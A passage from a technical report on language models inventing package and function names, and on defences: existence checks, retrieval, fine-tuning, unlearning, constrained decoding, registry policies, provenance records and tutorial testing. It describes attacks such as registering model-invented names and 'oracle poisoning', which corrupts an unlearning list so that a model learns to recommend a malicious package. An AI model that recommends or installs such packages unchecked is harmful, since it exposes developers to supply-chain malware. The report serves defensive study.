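Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by having them continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

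This is good evidence that an error in published text can reach several models and stay there. It is less certain that the error came through Common Crawl, because GPT-3 is also much larger than the two older models and may have memorized more. Because the test used passages from papers that contained the error, it shows that the models could reproduce the phrase in its original setting, but not how often they would use it when answering an ordinary question.

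More importantly, the phrase came from bad scanning and translation, not from a model, so the case covers only the later steps of the loop. Some of the newer papers may contain it because their authors used AI to write them, which would add one more step, but neither account proves this for any particular paper.

Such an error is hard to remove even after someone has found it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter that deleted every page with the phrase would also delete the articles explaining that the phrase is wrong. Filtering out an invented package name would likewise delete the security reports that warn about it.

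### How to test the whole loop

No published study appears to have traced an invented package or function from one model's output into a later model. This is difficult mainly because the later model may invent the same name by itself. All five models that Churilov tested produced the same 104 names, and it is still a conjecture that they learned these from shared text. Finding react-codeshift in a new model's answers would therefore not prove that the model had learned it from the copied skills.

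A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would collect several hundred names that an older model had invented and ask the registries to block them. They would then put a randomly chosen half into realistic tutorials and add the tutorials to a new model's training data, leaving out the other half. After training, they would ask the model ordinary programming questions that mention none of the names. If the included names appeared in 12% of the relevant answers and the excluded ones in 2%, the tutorials would account for about ten percentage points.

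Varying the number of tutorials per name from one to 1,000 would show how much repetition matters. Passing the tutorials through typical training-data filters first would provide the missing evidence on how many get through. The experiment would not require training a large model from scratch. For some of their tests, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through its training.

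Churilov accidentally published the universal names, which makes an easier but weaker test possible. Future models may be trained on the list. Researchers could measure how much more often those models produce the published names than earlier models did, then compare this with the change for unpublished names. Comparing changes is necessary because models already produced the published names more often than the unpublished ones before the list came out.

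Even so, the list appeared in only a few places, and it described the names as invented, which might teach a model to avoid them. If the published names did not become more common, that would be weak evidence about what happens to a wrong command repeated in hundreds of tutorials.

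## Trials of detection and prevention

The simplest defence against invented packages is an existence check, which looks up a name in the registry before anyone uses it. It is quick and works with any model.

### What an existence check catches

Suppose a model makes 1,000 package references and invents 4% of them, a typical rate for the recent models Churilov tested. An existence check stops each of the 40 invented references unless somebody has registered the name. In Churilov's data, strangers had registered about 1% of the invented names after six months. At that rate, an average of 0.4 of the 40 references would pass the check. If references passed independently of each other, about a third of such batches would contain at least one that passed.

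The check therefore stops about 99% of invented references, but that figure overstates the protection it gives. Most of the references it stops would only have produced an error message, because installing an unregistered package fails anyway. Those that pass may install an attacker's code, an objection that Spracklen and colleagues raised in their 2024 study.

The check adds little to what pip already does when a coding agent installs a package seconds after naming it. It is more useful to someone writing a tutorial, because a wrong command can stay online for years and a stranger may register the name in that time. A writer who checks before publishing can remove the name while it is still harmless.

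The 1% is also a share of distinct names, and some names come up more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 1,098 invented references in Churilov's test but used only 605 different names. An attacker who registered the most common ones would reach more users than the 1% suggests.

An existence check also accepts real packages that are wrong for the task, such as tabula for someone who needs tabula-py.

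### Correct names that the check rejects

A simple lookup can also raise false alarms. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, eight small models listed packages for Python tasks, and 24.7% of the names were invented. A program that checked only PyPI would have rejected 32.3% of the names, because the models also listed modules such as os and math, which come with Python. Nearly a quarter of its alarms would have been false. Also checking names against a list of Python's standard modules solves this problem.

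Import names are harder to handle. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* examined 1,134 code samples that six models wrote for ordinary Python tasks. The only imports missing from PyPI were cv2 and dateutil, which are the correct import names for opencv-python and python-dateutil. After the researchers added a table of 15 such pairs, no invented imports remained, so every alarm from a simple lookup would have been false. (The tasks mostly involved well-known libraries, which may explain why the rate was so much lower than Churilov's.)

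Software that extracts names from an answer can make mistakes too. The first detector in *Names Can Hurt* searched the whole answer, including ordinary sentences, and reported words such as "github" as invented packages. When one tester typed "Install requests, flask and pandas", the tool treated "and" as a package.

That detector was part of a system that prompted the model again whenever it found a suspicious name. The first version gave up on 79% of prompts because suspicious names remained. This fell to 57% when the researchers limited the search to code, and to 30% when they added a table of 24 import names and fixed a software mismatch. The three versions ran on overlapping sets of only 58 to 70 prompts, so the size of each improvement is uncertain, but much of the apparent hallucination in the first version was clearly detector error.

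The detector in *Names Can Hurt* uses a table to translate import names into package names, such as cv2 into opencv-python, but only when PyPI has no package under the original name. If it translated every name before lookup, it would approve `pip install cv2` even after an attacker had registered cv2.

The paper does not describe treating imports and install commands separately, so the detector would apparently approve `pip install cv2`, even though that command fails and somebody might register the name later. It would be safer to use the table only for imports and to look up names in install commands exactly as written.

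### Asking the model to check itself

A model can also classify names as real or fabricated. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo was the best of four models at this. On names from its own answers, it scored 0.89 for both precision (the share of its positive answers that were right) and recall (the share of positive cases it found). CodeLlama scored 0.66 and 0.60.

Even 89% accuracy would cause many false alarms, because most package references are real. If 40 of 1,000 references were invented, a model that judged 89% of both real and invented names correctly would reject about 36 invented names and 106 real ones, so about three-quarters of its rejections would be wrong.

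Unlike a lookup, self-checking might still catch an invented name after an attacker has registered it, because the model's judgement comes from its training. The 2024 study did not test this.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning

Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to reduce invented packages in the output of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. The first was retrieval, which adds relevant information to the prompt. For each of PyPI's 20,000 most popular packages, they had a model write questions that the package could help answer. This produced about 65,000 short statements, each linking a package to a topic. The software then added to each prompt the five statements closest to it in meaning.

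The second method was self-checking. The model assessed the names it had given and, if it judged any invalid, tried again up to five times. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, on 560,000 answers from the main experiment with the invented names removed.

| Method | DeepSeek: invented share of package references | CodeLlama: invented share of package references |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
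| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. When *PackMonitor* retested the fine-tuned models, DeepSeek's score dropped by about as much (72.6% to 45.7%), but CodeLlama's fell further than before, from 18.3% to 4.3%. The training data may explain the damage, since it taught the models to reply with lists of packages instead of code.

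*PackMonitor* also tested retrieval and self-checking on five small models with HFuzzer, a program in which another model writes tasks meant to provoke invented names. Retrieval lowered DeepSeek's rate of invented names from 8.39% to 5.77% but slightly raised Qwen2.5-Coder's, from 3.25% to 3.33%. Using both methods cut CodeLlama's rate from 6.27% to 1.30%, but CodeLlama also named only 231 packages instead of 1,004, so it may have left out many useful ones. DeepSeek took 2.65 times as long to answer with both methods.

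### Unlearning invented names

Unlearning means training a model to stop a particular behaviour while keeping its other abilities. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, developed a form of it for package names, which they call adaptive unlearning. It repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a set of programming prompts several times.
2. A program looks up the packages it names in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
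3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely, while keeping the model's other text close to what it was.
4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

This method gives the model good examples to imitate, as the earlier fine-tuning did, but also trains it directly against bad ones. In DeepSeek-Coder 7B, it cut the rate of invented packages from 21.23% to 2.56%, and the average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the coding average fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

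The researchers trained the models on 20 prompts known to provoke invented names, then tested them on 40 prompts that ChatGPT had written by rewording each training prompt twice. The results therefore show that the improvement carries over to new wording, but not whether it carries over to new programming tasks.

The method may also change more than package names. The researchers measured how far the 7B model's output probabilities had moved from the original model's. The change was 0.08 for ordinary code and 1.42 for questions about packages, which the paper presents as evidence of a precise edit, but it was 0.99 for general instructions. The coding tests don't measure whether answers to general instructions got worse. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, reduced invented packages only to 7.2%, but it changed those answers much less (0.07) and barely changed the coding average.

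An attacker could exploit this training by registering a name the model often invents before the researchers save PyPI's list. The program in step 2 would then mark the name as real, and step 3 would make the model recommend it more often. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" and say that developers must check the list for such names before training.

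Deleting the malicious package from PyPI would not undo the training, so the model could keep recommending the name. An older package list would contain fewer names registered by attackers, but training on it would teach the model to avoid real packages published since.

Even with a good list, the method rewards any name that exists. In one of the paper's examples, training made the model almost certain to recommend uvicorn and wsgiref for a web project. But wsgiref is already part of Python's standard library, so the user doesn't need to install it.

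### Allowing only listed names

*PackMonitor* prevents a model from writing an unlisted package name in the first place. It requires no further training and works as follows:

1. Before use, the software converts a list of 706,618 PyPI names into a map of every permitted sequence of characters.
2. While the model writes, the software watches for `pip install` inside a block of code. It leaves all other text alone.
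3. After that command, it works out which tokens could still lead to a listed name.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%.
5. It lets the name end only when the characters written so far form a complete name on the list.

Suppose the list contains only numpy, openpyxl and opencv-python, and the model has written `pip install opencv`. It gives a 60% probability to ending the line, 30% to "-python" and 10% to other tokens. The name "opencv" is not on the list, so the model can't end the line there. Only "-python" leads to a listed name, so its probability rises to 100%.

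The rate of invented packages fell to zero for all five models tested. The design guaranteed this result, because the software allowed only names on a saved list and the researchers counted any name missing from that list as invented. The guarantee covers only names after `pip install` in chat answers, not import lines, requirements files or the work of coding agents. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developers save the list, the software will allow it.

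An existence check that deleted every missing name would also bring the rate to zero. *PackMonitor* instead makes the model write another name. This helps in the OpenCV example, but if no suitable package exists, the model may recommend an unrelated one, and the user would not see the error message that would have exposed the mistake. The paper measures whether the recommended packages exist, not whether they suit the task. CodeLlama named 1,514 packages with *PackMonitor* and 1,004 without it, and it is unclear how many of the extra ones were useful.

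The models' HumanEval scores did not change. This is weak evidence that the method has no side effects, because HumanEval tests short functions that need no install commands, so the software probably never intervened. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, a delay of 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities as it generates text. A company that runs its own model has this access, but a customer of a commercial chatbot usually does not.

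### Seven defences compared

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, published in August 2026, compares seven defences that need no retraining. It tests them on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts for each of four programming languages. One defence is retrieval, another is self-checking, and the other five change how the model chooses tokens. The table gives the average rates of invented packages for the three most effective defences, calculated from the paper's results with each model weighted equally.

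| Language | No defence | Always the most likely token | Self-checking | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 34.7% | 33.4% | 13.3% |

Retrieval lowered the rate in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, and in 19 it did better than every other defence. In JavaScript, however, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, which the paper suggests was due to a problem with the npm search index or its settings.

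The test probably favoured retrieval in the other languages. A model had written the prompts from the descriptions of popular packages, and the retrieval system searched the registries that held those packages, so it could often find the package a prompt was based on. Real users may describe their problems in words that don't match any package description.

Some of the other defences damaged the code. One, called Nudging, uses a second model to replace tokens when the first is uncertain. With it, 29% of the Rust programs written by a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had syntax errors. The researchers also measured how many recommended packages were relevant to the task, since a model can avoid inventing names by recommending very few packages. On average, always choosing the most likely token gave the best balance between avoiding invented packages and recommending relevant ones.

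In another test, the prompts told the models to install packages that did not exist. Without a defence, the share of invented package names in Mistral 7B's output rose from 8–25%, depending on the language, to 47–77%. Retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations. The best result was 11.4%, for a small Gemma model in Python with retrieval. In most other cases, more than 30% of the names were invented even with the best defence.

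The comparison does not include checking whether each package named in the finished answer exists. That check would have removed every invented name in both tests, because the researchers counted those names with the same kind of lookup. Retrieval and self-checking are therefore most useful if they help the model find the right package, which a lookup can't do.

### Judging a package by its metadata

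A package that exists may still have a suspicious registry page. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* looks up each name on PyPI and, if the package exists, examines ten features with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Eight features describe the name, including its length and its similarity to popular packages. The other two are the number of maintainers and whether the page links to GitHub.

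Those last two features supplied 82% of the classifier's information, and a simple handwritten rule using only those two did just as well. Both scored almost perfectly, but the test sets contained only 2 to 12 invented names per model. If most of the invented names used for training were unregistered, they had no maintainers or links to record, and the classifier may have learned mainly to recognize missing information.

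An attacker could avoid suspicion by adding a GitHub link. Honest developers may also trigger false alarms. PyPI's public data often omits the number of maintainers, and according to the paper, the classifier could treat new, legitimate packages as suspicious for months.

About 90 of the detector's 179 flags in the main trial were for registered packages. The paper describes these as "squats or low-quality lookalikes", but the researchers did not inspect them all. At least 54 of the flags were for names that are also correct import names, including 36 for PIL, which programmers import after installing the package Pillow. PIL also exists as a separate PyPI package, so the detector never used the table of import names. If the models only imported PIL, all 36 flags were false alarms.

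This uncertainty affects the system's overall result. The system gave unflagged answers to 228 of 300 prompts (76%), 186 of them on the first attempt, 28 after a retry and 14 after it switched to a larger model. Some of the other 72 answers may have been correct.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, from June 2026, gives each alarm a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%. A package registered in the past 180 days with no author listed starts at 30%, as if 3 out of 10 earlier cases had been bad. After reviewers confirm s more bad cases and f false alarms, the estimate becomes

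(3 + s)/(10 + s + f)

Twenty false alarms with no bad cases would lower the estimate from 30% to 10%. A company could automatically block a package if its estimate is above 90% and ask a person to review anything above 20%.

The researchers tested the detector on the 1,134 ordinary code samples and 600 more from prompts about obscure or invented libraries. Of these samples, 244 contained an invented import. Using only registry lookups, the detector flagged 225 samples, 95.6% of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 244. A simple lookup would have scored perfectly, because the researchers used one to decide which imports were invented.

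Adding the metadata rules produced ten more alarms and lowered the share of correct alarms to 91.5%. All ten counted as false because they concerned two packages that exist and that the paper does not describe as malicious. The prompts had also named both packages, so the models had not made them up. The trial therefore contained no confirmed example of the attack that the metadata rules are meant to catch, and it shows how many false alarms the rules added but not whether they would stop an attacker.

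### Agents that search first

A coding agent can look for a project's official page before it downloads anything. Spira and colleagues combined 1,500 runs in which Cursor's command-line agent had to find one of five GitHub repositories. The agent gave a usable address in 1,381 runs. The address was correct in 877 of the 939 runs where the agent had searched the web first (93.4%), but in only 4 of the 442 where it had not (0.9%).

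Whether the agent searched depended on the model and the wording of the request, not on random assignment, and both may also have affected the answers in other ways. But the agent almost never succeeded without searching, so searching probably made most of the difference. Google's Gemini CLI showed a similar pattern in 500 runs with ten new repositories. It gave the correct address in 53 of the 74 runs in which it searched and in none of the other 426.

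Searching did not always help. Phrasing a request as a question usually led to a search, but even then all three models in Cursor were wrong about half the time for one repository, whose name resembled that of something else. Some agents often skip the search, so a developer who wants reliable results would also have to require it.

These tests involved repositories, but a search could help with packages in the same way. An agent can usually find out which package to install from the project's own website, whereas an existence check shows only that a name is taken. The agent still has to judge what it finds, because official instructions can be wrong, as Clerk's were, and attackers can write convincing documentation, as in the PromptMink campaign.

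### Invented functions and other false claims

Developers can check functions much as they check packages if they have a list of a library's functions. *PackMonitor* describes earlier software by Agrawal and colleagues that analyses a project's code while the model writes and steers the model away from functions unavailable in that project. Such a list is harder for an attacker to corrupt than a package registry, because outsiders can't normally add functions to someone else's library. But the list has to match the version the user has installed, since functions change between releases.

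Giving the model the library's documentation can also help, as it did in the cloud-services test by Jain and colleagues. That test was close to the best case for retrieval because the prompt already named the right function, which a real system would have to find first.

Other claims in documentation are harder to check. *LLM Ghostbusters* limits its method to subjects with a definite record of the facts, such as package registries and function specifications.

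None of these trials tested a detector of false claims about a project's licence or popularity. A program that checked a whole tutorial would also have to identify each claim and the project it refers to. That is probably harder than extracting package names, which caused many of the false alarms in *Names Can Hurt*.

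## Registry rules and records of origin

The defences tested so far depend on the model, or on the person or agent using it. A registry can protect everyone by preventing strangers from publishing packages under invented names.

### Prohibited names and placeholders

PyPI has a list of prohibited names that nobody can register. When a model recommends one of these names, the install command fails as it would for any unclaimed name, and an existence check correctly finds no such package.

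npm's placeholders for removed malware also keep attackers from claiming a name. Unlike a prohibited name, though, a placeholder passes an existence check.

Blocking a short list of names could have a large effect. The names that all five of Churilov's models invented account for 42% of the invented references in that test, and registries would need to block only the 53 names on the original list that outsiders could register. Blocking all 76,489 invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues collected would be far more intrusive. That number equals 9% of all the packages on PyPI, and honest developers might want some of the names.

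Researchers also need a way to report package names. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and that npm's support site redirected them to a bug-bounty programme unsuited to academic research.

Warning users about suspicious names would be milder than blocking the names, but it would still produce false alarms. In *Typo squatting on PyPI*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one developer objects that somebody would have to deal with all of them, including complaints from the maintainers of legitimate packages.

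Nobody appears to have measured how many attacks are prevented by prohibiting names or registering placeholders. PyPI could get a rough idea by counting refused attempts to register prohibited names.

### Reserving names in advance

Anyone can protect an unclaimed name by publishing an empty package under it, as Eriksen did with react-codeshift. *Slopsquatting for the common good*, another forum thread, describes two volunteers' effort to protect likely PyPI names that begin with "mcp-", a common prefix for tools that connect models to other software. One reply advised them to ask PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead. Another argued that invented names were the responsibility of people who code with models, not of PyPI.

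Prohibiting a name has practical advantages over having volunteers register an empty package under it. Volunteers have to keep their accounts secure for as long as the names are worth attacking, and anyone who broke into an account would control every name it held. An empty package also passes a check for whether the package exists, and PyPI may remove it under its own policy.

A protective reservation can look like preparation for an attack. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes 1,525 projects that someone registered in bulk and that contained no code. PyPI suspects that the names came from the commands of popular projects, as huggingface-cli did. The administrators first heard of the problem from a user to whom Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a nonexistent project. They thought the registrations might be a rehearsal for a later attack.

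PyPI responded by refusing new registrations from the email service inbox.ru. Such bans make it harder to create accounts in bulk, but they don't protect any particular package name and can exclude honest users. PyPI later began checking the reputation of email addresses and rejecting disposable ones, which allowed it to lift a restriction on outlook.com and hotmail.com. Neither announcement includes figures showing whether mass registration has declined.

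A registry can also reserve a whole prefix for one organization, as npm does with `@ember`. *PEP 752* proposes something similar for PyPI. One reservation would cover every name a model might invent under that prefix, but no names outside it.

In the forum discussion of the proposal, participants also discussed a name that seemed unclaimed because looking it up returned a "not found" error. They believed that someone had reserved it without ever publishing a package. A failed lookup therefore doesn't prove that an attacker could register the name.

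### Failed lookups

Registries could use their logs of failed lookups to decide which names to block. If thousands of computers a month request one missing package and only two request another, blocking the first is more urgent. Tests of models can't provide this information, because they show which packages models suggest but not which ones people try to install.

The logs don't show why a lookup failed. Someone may have mistyped a name, used an import name such as cv2 or followed an old tutorial. A badly configured company installer may also have requested a private package from the public registry. Publishing the logs would show attackers which invented names people try to install and which private names they could use for dependency confusion. A registry can avoid this by keeping the logs private and blocking names itself.

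The work would have to be largely automatic. PyPI handled 2.56 trillion requests in 2025 and has one full-time safety and security engineer, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. PyPI gained 130,000 new projects that year, or about 360 a day. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) puts the current figure at more than 900 a day and counts over 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference.

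No registry appears to have published a trial of this method. PyPI or npm could safely run one on old logs by checking how many of the most requested missing package names later carried malware.

### Lockfiles, approved lists and waiting periods

A company can also control what its computers install. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the package file changes. Later installations use the same files, even if someone has since published a malicious update.

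Lockfiles protect against hijacked packages more than invented ones. Larson reports 119,000 downloads of the compromised litellm releases before PyPI quarantined them, and estimates that 40% to 50% of installations did not specify a version. Those installations could pick up a malicious release automatically. But if an agent adds an invented package that an attacker has already registered, the lockfile will record the attacker's version, and colleagues who install from it will get the same version.

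A company can set its installer to reject any package that isn't on a list of reviewed and approved packages, even if the package exists on the public registry. This protects against invented names only if the review is careful, because a hurried reviewer may approve a plausible name after seeing that it exists.

Review may also take a lot of time. The security company Bloom estimates that coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). That is about 17 per working day. Many are presumably the same popular packages, which need approval only once.

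Waiting periods take less work, and they give scanners and other users time to find malware in new releases. GitHub says that in July 2026 Dependabot, its tool for updating a project's dependencies, began waiting three days before proposing a new release, except for security updates. This delay applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so it doesn't affect an agent that runs `npm install` with a new package name. Some installers, such as pnpm, let users set a minimum age for every package they download.

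How much a waiting period helps depends on how quickly someone finds the malware. Suppose one person a day tries to install a malicious package, starting on the day it appears. If the registry removes the package after two days, a three-day wait protects everyone. If the package stays up for 60 days, the same three-day wait protects only three of the 60 people. A 30-day wait would protect half of them.

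Removal can take much longer than three days, as it did for most of the PhantomRaven packages that Endor Labs found. A package under an invented name may also have few users who could notice a problem. GitHub doesn't report how many attacks its waiting period has stopped.

GitHub also made npm 12 block dependencies from outside web addresses unless the user allows them, so the PhantomRaven campaign's packages could no longer fetch their malicious code by default.

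### How a package gets a signed record of origin

A provenance record is a signed statement of who built a package, where and how. It usually starts with trusted publishing, which lets a project publish from an automated workflow without storing a long-lived password or access token that someone could steal. A workflow is a file of commands that a service such as GitHub runs automatically, for example when a project releases a new version.

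npm's *Trusted publishers* and PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describe most of the process, which works roughly as follows for a project on GitHub:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow file may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and workflow.
3. The registry compares the token with the maintainer's settings. If they match, it issues a credential that lasts only minutes.
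4. To sign the package, the workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one, with an identity token, to Sigstore, a public signing service.
5. Sigstore returns a certificate that ties the key to the repository's identity. The workflow signs a statement containing the package's hash and can then discard the private key.
6. Sigstore enters the signing in a public log, so that outsiders can detect certificates issued without good reason.

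The signed statement is called an attestation. npm creates one automatically when a public package comes from a public repository through trusted publishing on GitHub or GitLab. It doesn't yet do so for CircleCI, another service that supports trusted publishing.

An attestation lets a user detect whether anyone has altered the file since the workflow signed it. It also shows when a package's publisher changes. If every release has come from one repository and the next comes from another, the user has reason to investigate. Python's standard lockfile format, pylock.toml, can store attestation details for this comparison, as snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains.

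PyPI's documentation states that an attestation shows "where a PyPI package came from, but not whether you should trust it". William Woodruff makes the same point about trusted publishing in *You shouldn't trust trusted publishing*, and adds that PyPI deliberately makes it hard to use as a sign of quality.

A missing attestation is not strong evidence of danger either. In a sample check in npm's *Generating provenance statements*, only 74 of a project's 1,267 packages (6%) have verified attestations. This is only an illustration, but rejecting every package without an attestation would probably exclude much legitimate software.

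### A valid record for a malicious package

If an attacker had claimed react-codeshift before Eriksen did, they could have put password-stealing code in a public GitHub repository and built the package there. npm would then have shown a valid and accurate provenance record naming that repository and its workflow. A programmer who checked the signature would have learned that the package came from that repository, but not that a model had made up the name or that the developers of jscodeshift had nothing to do with the package.

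Comparing publishers over time wouldn't help, because the attacker would have published every release. The link to the source code is more useful, because a careful reader could follow it and find a new repository with an unknown owner, or even the malicious code itself.

No confirmed slopsquatting attack has used a provenance record, but several hijacked packages have. In June 2026, attackers published more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's `@redhat-cloud-services` prefix. According to *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), they used a compromised maintainer account to add a fake release workflow on temporary repository branches. npm accepted the packages because the workflow had the expected filename. The provenance records were valid and correctly named the temporary branches, but nobody checked them.

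In September, CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another compromised npm package with valid provenance (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*).

Attestations are more clearly useful after an attack. When attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics, its attestations helped investigators reconstruct what had happened, Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. This is one well-documented success, so it doesn't show how often attestations speed up an investigation.

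npm has also introduced staged publishing, in which a maintainer has to approve each release using two-factor authentication. Since September 2026, the maintainer can do so only after a malware scan has finished, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains. This makes it harder to hijack someone else's package. It is optional, though, so an attacker who owns a package under an invented name can simply leave it off.

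### The October 2026 npm flaw

Trusted publishing on npm also identified repositories by the owner's name and the repository's name, ignoring the permanent number that GitHub assigns to each repository. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository without updating npm, a stranger could often create a new one under the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish new versions of the package.

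Zorz reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way, with over a million downloads a month between them. Bloom tested the full attack on a package and repositories that it controlled, and the resulting release had a valid attestation. Because the new repository had the same address as the old one, a user who compared only addresses would not have noticed the change of publisher.

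Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. npm's documentation confirms that a new trusted-publishing setting expires unless the maintainer uses it successfully within two days, and that the first successful use ties it to the repository's "immutable identity". Neither the documentation nor GitHub's statement to Zorz makes clear whether settings already in use received the same protection. It is also unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

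Invented repositories and expired domains pose a similar problem. A name that looks permanent can pass to someone else, and software that checks only the name will accept whatever the new owner publishes.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, usually with their versions and suppliers. npm can generate one with a single command. A provenance record, by contrast, describes how one package was built.

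A bill of materials is most useful once someone has identified a malicious package. A company with 400 programs can search their bills of materials for the package's name and find the three programs that include it, without inspecting each one by hand. The search will miss anything that wasn't detected when the bills were generated, such as a script that a web page loads from a CDN.

A bill of materials would list a package with an invented name like any other. The list could help prevent an attack if a reviewer compared each new version with the previous one and questioned every unfamiliar name. A brief search found no study of how often such reviews expose an invented package.

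### Running a tutorial before publishing it

Documentation authors can catch many errors by running their instructions automatically. Python's standard library includes doctest, which runs the examples in documentation and compares the results with the output shown there. On its own, doctest can miss a wrong install command, because the right package may already be on the author's computer. The test should therefore start on a clean system and install packages using only the tutorial's commands.

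Such a test can catch mistakes that an existence check misses. If a tutorial on reading PDFs recommends `pip install tabula`, the installation may succeed, but the program will fail when it calls `tabula.read_pdf`, because that function belongs to tabula-py. The test would also reveal a missing Java requirement. It would probably have caught the wrong command in Alibaba's instructions too, because any later step that used the tool would have failed unless another package had installed it.

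Running untested instructions is risky because a stranger may already have registered an invented package name. The author should first look up every package and compare it with the project's own installation page, then run the test on an isolated system without passwords or access tokens. A malicious package that also did the expected job would still pass the test.

Links need a similar check of who controls them. A working link may lead to a domain that someone else has bought since the author first saw it. Repeating the tests weekly would catch deleted packages and dead links, but not a takeover that left everything working. To catch that, the author could save each package's publisher and repository number and look for changes. Attestations would help a documentation team with this check.

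If a claim can't be checked by running the code, such as which licence a project uses, the author can link to the project's own page and give the date they checked it, so readers know when the claim was last confirmed.

Two pages of npm's documentation show why dates are useful. *Trusted publishers* gives the npm versions the feature requires and the dates its default settings changed. *Generating provenance statements* still calls attestations "such a new feature", although GitHub's *npm provenance general availability* (2023) announced them in September 2023.

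Missing version numbers can mislead readers in the same way. Zorz's October 2026 article describes npm as running install scripts automatically on every machine, which is true only of versions from before the default changed. *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* (Rojas, 2026) dates that change to 8 July.

Software projects have long run the examples in their documentation to test them, but a brief search found no project or platform that introduced such tests for AI-written documentation in 2025 or 2026 and then measured their effect on errors.

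### Labelling machine-written text

Some publishers attach a record of origin to the text itself. Machine Herald's *All Provenance Records* (2026) includes one for a machine-written article from May 2026 that cites several pages on npm's new publishing rules. The record lists the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), the time and five sources, and includes signatures from the contributor and the publisher.

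A reader can use the sources to check the article. The signatures, like those on packages, can confirm who issued the record but not whether the article is accurate. Readers also have to trust the publisher to be honest about which model wrote the text.

If authors don't disclose their use of AI, a platform can try to detect it. Author Media's *For Week Ending July 31, 2026* (2026) reports that a new detection tool on the publishing platform Substack was flagging human writers, but gives no error rate. The error rates of Open Pangram, the detector Visokay and colleagues used, show how large the problem could be.

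Suppose a site has 1,000 English tutorials, of which a model wrote 300. At those rates, the detector would correctly label about 218 of the 300 and miss 82. It would also label about 32 of the 700 human-written tutorials as machine-written, so roughly one in eight of its machine-written labels would be wrong.

Reliable disclosure of AI authorship would make it easier to audit how often AI-written documentation is wrong, though even a correct label doesn't show whether a particular tutorial contains an invented package.
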